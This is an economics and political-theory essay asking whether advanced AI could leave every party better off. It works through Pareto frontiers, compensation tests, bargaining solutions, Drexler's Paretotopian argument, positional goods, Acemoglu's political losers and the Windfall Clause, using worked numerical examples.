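# Can the AI Transition Leave Everyone Better Off? Pareto Frontier Expansion and Its Critics

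## What it means for a technology to make everyone better off

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, measured from a stated baseline. Economists like the concept because it lets them approve of a change without weighing one person's gain against another's loss, but few large changes meet such a strict standard. Advanced AI seems unlikely to meet it, since it could cut some people's wages and shift power between companies and between states. Some writers on AI nevertheless argue that it would increase how much the world can produce by so much that every major party could come out ahead, and that rivals therefore have more to gain from a careful, shared transition than from trying to win. Their argument borrows from welfare economics and bargaining theory, and much of it depends on what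 those theories establish.

### The frontier and its division

Suppose that two parties, A and B, can divide a total of 1 between them. Their feasible set is all the outcomes they could reach together with given technology and institutions. Here it contains every pair of payoffs that adds up to 1 or less. At (0.4, 0.4), writing A's payoff first, 0.2 goes unused. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) is a Pareto improvement because both parties gain. That point lies on the Pareto frontier, the outer edge of the feasible set, where no party can gain unless another loses. Moving along the frontier from there to (0.7, 0.3) is zero-sum because A's gain equals B's loss.

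Now suppose a new technology raises the total to 1.5. The frontier shifts outward and the situation becomes positive-sum, meaning that both parties can gain, for instance at (0.75, 0.75). But (1.2, 0.3) is also on the new frontier, and there B has less than before. Only the middle third of the new frontier, where A receives between 0.5 and 1, leaves neither party worse off than at (0.5, 0.5). Choosing a point on the frontier is still zero-sum, because each extra 0.1 for A means 0.1 less for B. So even a reliable forecast that AI will raise world output doesn't show who will gain. *Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses the same distinction between shifts of a frontier and moves along it in its account of how institutions shape prosperity.

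The payoffs in this example measure welfare, and their outer edge is a utility frontier. Forecasts about AI mostly concern the production-possibility frontier, which marks the largest combinations of goods and services an economy can produce. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that machine superintelligence, AI far beyond human cognitive ability, could expand this production frontier much further and faster than ordinary progress does. More goods mean more welfare for everyone only if society can move some of them from winners to losers without losing too much in the process. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, show that a larger production frontier automatically brings a larger utility frontier if markets otherwise work well and governments can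 use lump-sum transfers (fixed payments that do not depend on how much anyone works or invests), but may not if either condition fails.

### Better off than what, and judged when

Whether an agreement on AI makes everyone better off depends on the baseline. Suppose A and B each have 0.5 today, and the agreement would give A 0.9 and B 0.55. Both gain compared with today. But without AI, ordinary growth might have brought A to 0.7 and B to 0.6, and B loses against that baseline. An uncontrolled race to build AI might leave A with 0.3 and B with 0.2, so the agreement is much better for both than a race. Almost any orderly outcome would be. A race may still be the right baseline for a government that cannot stop its rivals, but it is a poor basis for telling people who have lost their jobs that they have gained.

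Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that forgoing superintelligence is also risky, noting that about 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, the launch increases life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year assumption. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would drop to about 33%.

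That calculation is made before anyone knows how the gamble turns out. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140 even at a 90% risk of extinction. The same launch can therefore be an improvement ex ante, before the outcome is known, and a catastrophe ex post. A longer expected life also doesn't guarantee an improvement ex ante, since people may reasonably dislike such bets. Bostrom grants that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and later versions of the model allow for this risk aversion.

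A launch date that is best on average can also be worse for some people. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable do, so a date that suits a frail 80-year-old may be a loss for a healthy 20-year-old who could have waited for safer systems. Most people exposed to the risk also have no say. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk. They conclude that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits if things go well. Their more general principle is to compensate people for being exposed to the risk, because those who die from it can't be compensated afterward.

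### Compensation that nobody has to pay

If strict Pareto improvements are so rare, economists need a weaker standard for judging reforms. The usual one dates from 1939, when Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a compensation test. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* illustrates it with Kaldor's own example, the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports into Britain. Repeal made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, it was desirable if those who gained could have fully compensated the landowners and still been better off. Kaldor thought that whether they should actually pay was "a political question" outside the economist's competence.

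A change that passes the test is a potential Pareto improvement. For example, in the move from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.3), A gains 0.7 and B loses 0.2, so A could compensate B in full and still be 0.5 ahead. But the move passes even if A transfers nothing and B ends up 0.2 worse off. People often miss this distinction when they talk loosely about shared gains from AI. "Everyone could be better off" describes the size of the feasible set, but B's welfare depends on which point in that set is reached.

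The test also has logical problems. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a reform increases the supply of one good and reduces that of another, both the reform and its reversal can pass the test. In 1950 Paul Samuelson proposed requiring that the new utility frontier lie entirely outside the old one, so that the new situation offers more whatever the distribution. Lozada (2021) argues that in an economy with production, a move to larger total quantities of goods passes Kaldor's version of the test even if it makes everyone worse off. AI might well be the kind of change Scitovsky described if, for example, it brings more goods but less security. In that case, a larger economy would not by itself show that the utility frontier had moved outward everywhere.

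### When innovation really is a Pareto improvement

Korinek and Stiglitz write that economists set themselves "too easy a goal" when they say only that progress can benefit everybody. They examine a series of settings, from the most favourable to the least.

In the ideal setting, people buy insurance against innovation before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. When the innovation arrives, the winners pay the losers under contract, and everyone gains. Real workers have no such insurance because contracts about something not yet invented are hard to write, innovators know more than the people they would insure, and full insurance would weaken innovators' incentive to innovate. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that taxing the winners to compensate the losers does what a complete insurance market would have done, so opponents of redistribution cannot appeal to the ideal free market.

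When that insurance is missing but markets otherwise work and transfers cost nothing, the utility frontier moves out and everyone gains if somebody makes the transfers. Without them, workers may end up worse off than before, and it is rational for them to resist, as the Luddites resisted textile machinery.

Transfers usually cost something. If taxing innovators destroys enough output, the frontier that society can actually reach may pass inside the workers' starting point, and no available policy can fully compensate them. *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017), a set of slides for the same project, says that the costs are "almost surely" small enough for a Pareto improvement. The paper is more guarded. It argues that changes to patents, competition law and public spending widen the options beyond taxes, but it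 does not rule out that full compensation could be impossible.

Even when redistribution costs nothing, market failures can keep a new technology from making everyone better off. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming before the Great Depression. Better methods lowered crop prices and farm incomes, farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities, and their reduced spending hurt urban workers too. Finally, private inventors may develop technologies that are profitable for them but shrink the utility frontier for everyone else, as some kinds of high-frequency trading may do. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this last problem applies to most AI innovation.

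Their model of machines that replace workers shows why they are fairly hopeful about compensation. Suppose output equals the square root of capital times labour, with 100 units of capital and 100 human workers. Output is then 100, and capital and labour earn 50 each. Adding 21 machine workers, each a perfect substitute for a human, raises output to 110. The machines earn about 9.5 and capital earns 55, while human wages fall from 50 to about 45.5. The owners of capital receive a windfall of 5, which is enough to repay the workers' loss of about 4.5. For a very small addition of machines, the windfall equals the loss, so income moves from workers to capital owners even as total output grows. Taxing the windfall would not discourage investment, since the capital already exists, but tax authorities would have to tell old capital from new.

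In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) calculate how large a tax would have to be in a model where labour itself builds the AI. Workers who build the AI gain, and workers it can replace lose. In the simplest version, the two groups are equally large and equally important to the rest of the economy, and only the builders can make AI. Before AI enters, output is 1 and each group earns 0.5. Their formulas give the following results, where an AI productivity of 1 is the level at which firms start to adopt AI.

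| AI productivity | Output | Builders' wage | Replaceable workers' wage | Tax on builders that restores the others to 0.5 | Tax that keeps both groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 19% | 47% |

Fully compensating the losers gets harder and then easier as AI improves, because the builders' gains eventually outpace the others' losses, while keeping the groups equal only gets harder. "Sharing the gains" therefore covers two different political tasks. The reassuring numbers assume that everyone works the same amount whatever the tax, so redistribution does not reduce output. The model also starts with competing AI producers. When Jackson and Kanik instead let a monopolist supply AI, a tax on monopoly profits alone cannot cover the losses in the early stages.

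No government is obliged to levy these taxes. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), if AI comes to do all economically valuable work and governments do not redistribute, the gains will probably go to a narrow group such as the owners of AI labs and data centres. Korinek and Stiglitz set aside whether politics would produce the right policies. In this literature, "everyone" nearly always means every broad group. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that clear Pareto improvements become very hard to find if one counts every person, since even a successful entrepreneur may lose to a better one.

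### How a party can lose from a larger feasible set

Taxes need a government, and rival states do not share one. They divide gains by bargaining, and a party can lose in bargaining even though it agrees freely to the outcome. *Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) sets out the standard theory, which John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the feasible set and each party's fallback, the payoff it gets if they reach no agreement. Nash's solution is the feasible point that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks, (a − dA) × (b − dB), where a and b are the payoffs and dA and dB the fallbacks. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It leaves no way to make one party better off without making the other worse off, treats identical parties identically, does not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, and gives the same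 answer when options the parties would not have chosen are removed.

This last condition means that one party can lose when the set of possible outcomes grows, which Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, took as grounds for a different rule. *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015) gives an example. Both fallbacks are 0, and the frontier runs in straight lines through (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). Nash's solution is (0.75, 0.75). The set then grows so that its corners are (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). For any positive payoff to A, the most that B could receive has risen. Yet the product of gains is now largest at (1, 0.7), so B's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7. This happens because A can now gain a great deal while B loses little. Moving along the new frontier from (0.75, 0.775) to (1, 0.7) raises A's payoff by a third and cuts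 B's by about a tenth, which increases the product.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the problematic condition with monotonicity, which requires that B not lose if B's best available payoff rises for every level A might demand and A's maximum stays the same. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the example, both parties' payoffs rise from 0.75 to about 0.77. Whether B loses therefore depends on the bargaining rule, which the shape of the feasible set does not determine.

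*Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) found that two parties always both gain under either rule when they are merely dividing more of a single good. This guarantee fails in more complicated settings. It also assumes that the parties' fallbacks stay fixed, and a technology as powerful as AI may well change them.

In the earlier example, A and B split a total of 1 evenly, and each had a fallback of 0. Suppose a technology raises the total to 1.5 but also lets A secure 1.2 alone. Only 0.3 is left to bargain over. Nash's solution splits that evenly, so A gets 1.35 and B gets 0.15, down from 0.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same result, so switching to that rule does not help B. Better outside options generally help whoever holds them, and Rachmilevitch (2010) makes this one of the defining properties of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in *A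 characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*. B is still right to accept the deal, because refusing would leave it with nothing. The deal is therefore a Pareto improvement over the new fallbacks, even though B gets 70% less than it did before the technology arrived.

More generally, if the total is T and A's fallback is d, B receives (T − d)/2. This is less than the original 0.5 exactly when d exceeds T − 1, meaning that A's fallback has grown by more than the total has. If the total grew a thousandfold, as in the scenarios of the engineer Eric Drexler, B would lose in absolute terms only if A's fallback exceeded 999 out of 1,000, which would require A to have close to complete dominance.

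## The argument that abundance gives rivals a reason to cooperate

If AI made the total a thousand times larger, B would be poorer only in extreme cases, but that alone gives A no reason to share. Drexler's argument is that A would risk a great deal by trying to take nearly everything, and would gain little by succeeding. Drexler (2018), in a talk titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, presented it to an audience of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Drexler's 2024 essay of the same title spells out the assumptions about utility. Both describe what Drexler calls Paretotopian outcomes, reachable futures that a wide range of today's actors would strongly prefer to the present. The argument has four premises:

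1. Advanced AI will expand the resources available to the parties enormously, perhaps a thousandfold.
2. The more resources a party has, the less it values each further unit.
3. A party that tries to take far more than others find reasonable risks a conflict that could destroy the gains.
4. Decision-makers see this in advance and treat the whole expansion as a single decision.

If these are true, even a selfish party does best to aim for a division that the others find reasonable.

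Drexler compares a 50% expansion with a thousandfold one. Suppose A and B hold 0.5 each and A then takes 90% of the new total. After a 50% expansion, B has 0.15, down from 0.5. After a thousandfold expansion, B's 10% comes to 100, or 200 times what it started with. A large expansion can therefore make everyone much richer even when the total is divided very unequally. B has less reason to fight over the exact terms, but A could still want the 90%.

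### What a grab puts at risk

Drexler says that "greed brings risk" without saying how much risk it takes to deter a grab. That amount can be calculated with a simple model of two rivals, A and B. The total grows from 1 to T, and A can either accept an even split or try for 90%. If the attempt fails, the conflict wipes out the expansion and A is back at 0.5.

With logarithmic utility, which Drexler uses for illustration, every doubling of resources adds the same utility. For A, an even split is then worth ln T more than a failed grab, and a successful grab is worth ln 1.8, or about 0.59, more than an even split. Sharing is better for A whenever the chance of failure exceeds ln 1.8 / (ln T + ln 1.8). With linear utility, where every extra unit of resources adds the same utility, the threshold is 0.4T / (0.9T − 0.5).

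The last column of the table assumes a relative risk aversion of 1.4, the figure that US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). Higher numbers mean that extra resources lose their value faster. Linear utility has a relative risk aversion of 0, and logarithmic utility has 1.

| Growth of the total | Chance of failure that deters a grab, linear utility | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 1.4 |
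|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 71% | 59% | 54% |
| 10 times | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| 100 times | 45% | 11% | 4% |
| 1,000 times | 44% | 8% | 1% |

So with logarithmic utility and a 50% expansion, A should attempt the grab unless it is more likely than not to fail. With a thousandfold expansion, an 8% chance of failure is enough to deter A.

Under logarithmic utility, the extra share keeps its value however rich everyone becomes. Taking 90% instead of 50% is worth ln 1.8 at every scale, while the amount that A stands to lose grows. Drexler acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote to the 2024 essay. A logarithmic model treats a rise in personal income from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal in value to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, yet most people who now receive $100,000 would care far more about the first. Drexler takes this to show that the value of an outcome depends on the situation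 from which people view it, so someone deciding today would see little difference between two enormous fortunes. This psychological claim is plausible for personal consumption. The 1.4 column shows a similar result without any change of perspective, because there the value of the extra share shrinks as the total grows.

The footnote adds that a series of small decisions differs from one large decision, and in the model the difference matters a great deal. Suppose the thousandfold expansion arrives as ten doublings. At each one, A decides again whether to grab, and if it tries and fails, it loses only the latest doubling. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is then 46% at every step. A government that plans one budget or one election ahead may face something closer to this series than to Drexler's single choice.

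The low thresholds also depend on A losing nearly all of the expansion if its grab fails. If the loser still ended up with 10% of the new total, the threshold would be about 27% however large the total became. Drexler can reply that conflict between powers armed with advanced AI might destroy far more than the gains, and he mentions global destruction as a possible result. That danger is a good reason for caution, but it would be one even if AI produced no abundance. If failure left A with a tenth of its present holdings, the threshold for an expansion of only 50% would fall from 59% to 18%.

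A party with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals, could also estimate its chance of failure at below 8%. The argument would then favor the grab under logarithmic utility.

The linear column describes actors whose aims can never be fully satisfied. Drexler points out that some desires are satiable, which is surely true of food, housing and most other consumption, but some people have aims that are not. Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates that between 10^18 and 10^20 stars are within reach, and that their resources could support something like 10^35 human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe. To someone who wants as many such lives as possible and counts each one equally, twice as many stars are twice as good. No expansion brings this actor's threshold below 44%. The argument is therefore more persuasive to people who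 want to live well than to people who want to remake the universe, and one person of the second kind in a powerful position would be enough to cause trouble.

### When generosity costs almost nothing

Drexler relies on self-interest. Bostrom and colleagues add that a rich enough actor can do a great deal of good with a tiny part of its wealth, which gives it a reason to share even with those too weak to fight. They imagine spending 5% of world output on a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this would cost about $300 trillion a year, so the world economy would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its size in 2017 depending on how one compares prices between countries. That takes about six doublings, or about 210 years at the pace of the past century, when world output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. The economist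 Robin Hanson, whom they cite, has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives.

Their other example is a state so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. A poor state that gave 0.1% would achieve little more than if it gave nothing. If the very rich state gave 0.1% instead of nothing, the difference would be enormous, though raising the share from 0.1% to 10% might matter much less. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They conclude that in a world of plenty, ensuring that altruism never falls to zero matters more than raising its average level.

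The same reasoning applies to values other than human welfare. A planner who cares only slightly about animals might permit factory farming while the economy is small, because it makes meat cheaper, but would discourage it once the economy is large enough. A planner who doesn't care about animals at all would never discourage it, however large the economy became.

This makes the distribution of power less important for ending poverty, since almost any ruler with a trace of goodwill would do it. But the argument covers only aims that compete with stronger ones for resources and that nobody actively opposes. A ruler who wants a minority to lose its religion or its political rights won't become tolerant just because resources are abundant. And people who live on 0.1% of another actor's output might be comfortable for generations, but they would depend on that actor's continuing goodwill and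 have no say in whether the payments continue.

### Insurance while nobody knows who will win

Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason to agree early to share. Nobody yet knows who will develop advanced AI first, so the parties are partly behind a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's place under them. If extra wealth matters less to each party the richer it gets, all of them gain from an agreement that the winner will share, as in the ideal insurance against innovation that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. The agreement could also provide the compensation for risk that Bostrom and colleagues call for.

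They think this extends to power. They suggest that most people would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. That seems right about most people, but those who rise to the top of governments and large companies may want control more, and they are the ones who would have to sign an agreement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the United States and China, which could agree in advance that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to each country than a 20% chance of having everything. This again depends on diminishing returns, because with linear utility both options are worth the same. They also note that the countries would have to agree before superintelligence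 exists, because afterward the winner no longer has an incentive to share.

The logarithmic model makes the case for insurance suspiciously strong. Suppose the total grows a thousandfold, the winner takes all the gains and the loser stays at 0.5. A party with a 60% chance of winning should then accept any guaranteed share above about 5%. A government that thought it was ahead in AI seems unlikely to agree to this. Perhaps governments don't value national resources the way a household values income, or perhaps they don't believe the total will grow a thousandfold. Either explanation would also be a problem for Drexler's argument.

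Abundance might still change states' incentives without a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a smaller share of a much larger total can exceed what a state should expect from competing, so a well-informed state would put more effort into managing the transition safely and less into enlarging its share. They also expect richer societies to be more cautious, because people who have more will pay proportionally more to avoid catastrophic losses. This caution helps only if the wealth arrives before the dangers. Drexler's argument requires the parties to show restraint while they are still comparatively poor, based on a forecast.

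Rivals may also want a deal and still fail to reach one. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several reasons why agreements that would benefit both sides don't happen today. The parties may never discover the opportunity, negotiating may take too much time or money, one side may be unwilling to reveal private information, or the two sides may be unable to commit credibly. Biological weapons are an example of the last problem. All major countries would probably prefer a world in which nobody develops them, but an agreement not to develop them is very hard to verify and enforce.

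AI could help with each of these. Many AI brokers could search for possible deals, and monitoring tools that protect privacy could check compliance. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that two sides could send AI delegates that share secrets with each other, output only the agreed terms and retain nothing else. Such tools would let parties reach deals in the feasible set that mistrust now prevents. But both sides would have to trust the delegates and the monitors, and the most capable tools may arrive only after the opportunity for mutual insurance has passed. The proposal is most useful if fairly modest AI systems can already perform these tasks.

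### What AI cannot make abundant

All of this assumes that AI will greatly increase the supply of what the parties want. In *The Mirage of Abundance*, the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal (2026) denies that it can do so for everything they want. Tyssedal argues that powerful AI will not end scarcity, so conflicts of interest will persist, and with them incentives to misuse AI. The argument draws on the economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term "positional goods" in 1976. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

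Supply can be fixed for physical reasons, as with Old Master paintings or natural landscapes, or for social reasons. A status symbol loses its appeal when everyone owns one, and a beach is no longer undiscovered once tourists arrive. Leadership jobs are another of Hirsch's examples, because a top position becomes different and less attractive when it is shared.

Access to such goods depends on a person's rank, for example in income or education. If three attractive jobs are open, the three best-qualified applicants get them. If all the applicants study for longer to improve their chances, there are still only three jobs, and everyone has spent more for the same result. Competition for positional goods can therefore leave the competitors worse off as a group, and growth may give them more to spend on competing.

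Land is an example of how this limits Drexler's argument. Suppose A and B start with equal incomes and always spend the same fraction of them on a fixed stock of land, so each gets half. After a thousandfold expansion that A divides 90 to 10, B is 200 times richer, but the price of land has risen with total income and B can now afford only a tenth of the land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model with one good that is cheap to reproduce and one that is fixed. In that model, falling production costs are not enough for abundance, and very high consumption can coexist with concentrated access to whatever remains scarce. Even the reproducible good may stay expensive if a company with market power keeps its price above cost.

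Drexler replies that great wealth reduces the conflict over status but does not remove it. Everyone could have a high standard of living despite large gaps in wealth, and an agreement could leave the ranking as it is. Drexler imagines billionaires still on top and building starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. This would reassure those who fear losing their rank, but it offers less to a rising power that wants to move up.

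How much this damages the argument depends on how much the parties care about rank. Suppose half of A's utility depends on the logarithm of its resources and half on the logarithm of its share, and a failed grab returns both parties to 0.5. With a thousandfold expansion, the chance of failure needed to deter a grab is about 15%, up from 8% when A cares only about resources. If rank makes up nine-tenths of what A cares about, it rises to 46%. If A cares only about rank, no risk of failure deters it, because a failed grab leaves it with the same share as an even split. Tyssedal is therefore right that the incentive to misuse AI would survive. But Drexler's argument requires only that other considerations outweigh that incentive, and for parties with ordinary mixed motives they still could.

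Power is the positional good that matters most between states. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic", but argues that well-designed defences could keep each party secure even if their resources were very unequal.

### Leaders who doubt the forecast

The prospect of abundance can influence only people who believe in it. In 2018, Drexler treated this as the central practical obstacle, saying there was no overlap between the technologies policymakers found credible and those that physics and engineering made realistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, if it comes soon, to surprise many decision-makers. *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) names institutional inertia and expectations formed by thousands of years of conflict between states as further obstacles.

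In the model, an adviser who wants restraint doesn't have to convince a sceptical leader completely, because even partial belief in a large expansion makes a grab easier to deter. If a leader with logarithmic utility expects only 50% growth, it takes a 59% risk of failure to deter a grab. If the leader gives a thousandfold expansion a 10% chance and otherwise expects 50% growth, the required risk falls to 36%. If the chance is 50%, it falls to 14%.

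Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) argues that the most useful part of the forecast, that AI will eventually expand what people can build and do, is also the easiest to defend. Nobody can reliably predict which country will reach which capability next year, which makes a bid for dominance risky. A leader could accept both points without believing any particular timetable.

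Drexler proposes preparing agreements before the remaining doubters are convinced. Researchers and unofficial diplomats would start from possibilities that already sound plausible, such as very cheap solar power or widespread automation, and develop policies acceptable to groups as different as the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. Governments could keep the draft agreements as contingency plans. When events discredited the old assumptions, leaders would already have a worked-out alternative to an arms race, and each would know that the others had seen it too.

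Political leaders are most likely to believe in radical abundance once AI is visibly transforming the economy. By then they may also have a good idea who is ahead, and the party that is ahead will have less reason to insure itself against losing. Draft agreements shorten the delay between belief and action, but they would have to shorten it enough for governments to sign while that party is still unsure of winning.

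## Why a party may refuse a larger total

Even a well-prepared agreement can fail because one party prefers a smaller total. Ruling groups have repeatedly blocked technologies and reforms that would have enriched their own countries, even though a government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. Acemoglu explains why with a utility-technology possibilities frontier, which shows the best combinations of utility that two groups, such as rich and poor, can reach when technology is partly a choice. A society can move toward the point that suits the rich by weakening unions, or by developing machines that replace workers instead of tools that make them more productive. The frontier bends backward at its ends because a group that takes too much discourages work and investment so much that it ends up with less.

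### Losing income and losing power

Suppose a ruling elite has an income of 1, and a new technology would make the country richer but cut the elite's income to 0.5, perhaps by ending a monopoly. The elite will welcome the technology if it can tax the winners enough to bring its income up to 1.5, but will resist if no available tax brings it back to at least 1. Acemoglu calls such groups economic losers. In nineteenth-century South Africa, for instance, European colonists took land from prospering Black farmers, partly to remove competitors and partly to secure cheap labour for their own farms and mines.

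Even when a suitable tax exists, an elite may resist growth if it fears losing the power to collect that tax. Acemoglu calls such groups political losers. The Russian and Habsburg empires resisted railways and factories because their rulers expected unrest to follow. Friedrich von Gentz, a Habsburg official, did not want the masses to become prosperous and independent, and asked, "How could we otherwise rule over them?"

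In Acemoglu's model, the elite receives the higher income for one period. It then either loses power for good, with probability p, or keeps it forever. If each period counts δ times as much as the one before, the elite in this example blocks the technology whenever

δp > (1.5 − 1) / (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.5.

With δ at 0.95, that means a more than 53% risk of losing power. A more patient elite is harder to persuade because it cares more about the years after its fall. A larger gain makes it easier to persuade. If the technology offered the elite 10 instead of 1.5, the elite would resist only if it were almost certain to lose power. (With logarithmic utility, the thresholds are 39% for 1.5 and 81% for 10.) If the elite would have more than 1 even out of power, it has no economic reason to resist. A thousandfold expansion might well achieve that, although von Gentz's question suggests that some rulers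 care about ruling for its own sake.

In a democracy, AI could make citizens the political losers. Today they can vote to tax the owners of AI, and they can strike if the government ignores them. Both kinds of power may weaken once AI does most of the work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators now need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would remove this need. So even citizens who expect AI and a generous tax to raise their income may reasonably oppose AI if they doubt the tax will last. Unlike the risk in Acemoglu's model, theirs may also recur. A 5% chance each year of losing the power to enforce the tax becomes a 64% chance over 20 years.

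Acemoglu's work on democratization suggests one remedy. When the poor threatened revolution, the rich could promise them a larger share, but everyone knew the rich might break that promise once the threat had passed. Extending the vote made the promise credible because it gave the poor lasting power to enforce it. The equivalent for AI would be to give citizens a permanent say over AI systems or the companies that own them, in addition to payments.

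Acemoglu also doubts that every kind of AI enlarges the total. Companies may automate tasks that people still do better, partly because their leaders regard workers as dispensable, and this can shift the frontier inward. When it does, people who oppose the automation are not refusing a larger total. AI that makes workers more productive would shift the frontier outward and spread the gains more evenly. This objection weakens as AI surpasses people at the tasks it takes over, but the objection about power does not.

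### Promising the windfall in advance

One proposal tries to secure the compensation before anyone has the profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies legally commit themselves to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The obligation depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, and works like income tax brackets:

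| Profits as a share of world product | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion a year, roughly a tenth of its profits. Split among ten billion people, this is about $49 each, which would not compensate anyone for losing a job. A company whose profits equaled half of world product would owe about 22% of world product, which would be a serious transfer.

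The clause is attractive to companies because signing it costs little as long as a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues put the present value of the commitment at about $649 million for a company that has a 1% chance of the $5 trillion outcome and would owe the same amount every year afterward. That is only about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argue that US corporate law would probably permit such a pledge, because courts judge a decision by its expected cost at the time managers make it. The clause also requires only the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority, and it can send money across borders, which most taxes do not.

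O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, and that companies may use loopholes or refuse to pay. They also want signatories to remain competitive, since otherwise companies that never signed could overtake them and collect the windfall. The clause might help economic losers, but it does little for political losers. A company earning half of world product could be stronger than most of the courts and governments that would have to make it pay.

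### Relative gains between states

States have no common government to tax them, so they must agree on a division themselves. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that negotiations over global communications were mostly about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, and that the more powerful states usually decided. Where one side could act alone and states disagreed on basic principles, as with satellite imaging, they made no common rules. They did make rules for dividing the radio spectrum, because no state could settle the matter alone, but they rewrote those rules as the balance of power changed.

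James Fearon generalizes this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). States must first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then enforce it. The more they care about the future, the easier enforcement becomes, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for a long time. If an agreement fixed shares of a vastly larger economy for generations, a party would have strong reason to hold out for a better share.

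Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argues that a state may reject an agreement that offers it large absolute gains if its partner would gain more, because nothing protects states from one another. Such a state cares about relative gains, meaning how its gains compare with its partner's. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's formula for this concern, in which a state's utility is its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own, where k is the state's sensitivity to that gap.

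The formula is equivalent to valuing one's own gain minus r times the rival's, where r = k/(1 + k). A state with r = 0 cares only about its own gain, and one with r close to 1 cares almost entirely about the gap. If A and B both reason this way, each accepts only if its own gain is at least r times the other's, so the ratio of their gains must lie between r and 1/r. This condition does not depend on the total, so doubling both gains cannot turn a refusal into an acceptance.

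If A and B start with 0.5 each, and the total grows a thousandfold and is split 90 to 10 in A's favor, A gains 899.5 and B gains 99.5. B accepts only if r is below about 0.11. If each side measures its gains in logarithmic utility, the limit rises to about 0.71. The next table gives the limit for other totals.

| Growth of the total, split 90 to 10 | Highest r at which B accepts, linear utility | Logarithmic utility |
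|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 100 times | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 times | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.11 | 0.85 |

Abundance helps in the logarithmic column because it makes the two sides' gains in utility more equal. Logarithmic utility is a reasonable assumption for consumption. But the linear column seems closer to how a general would compare arsenals, because a rival with nine times as many weapons is still a threat however rich both countries are.

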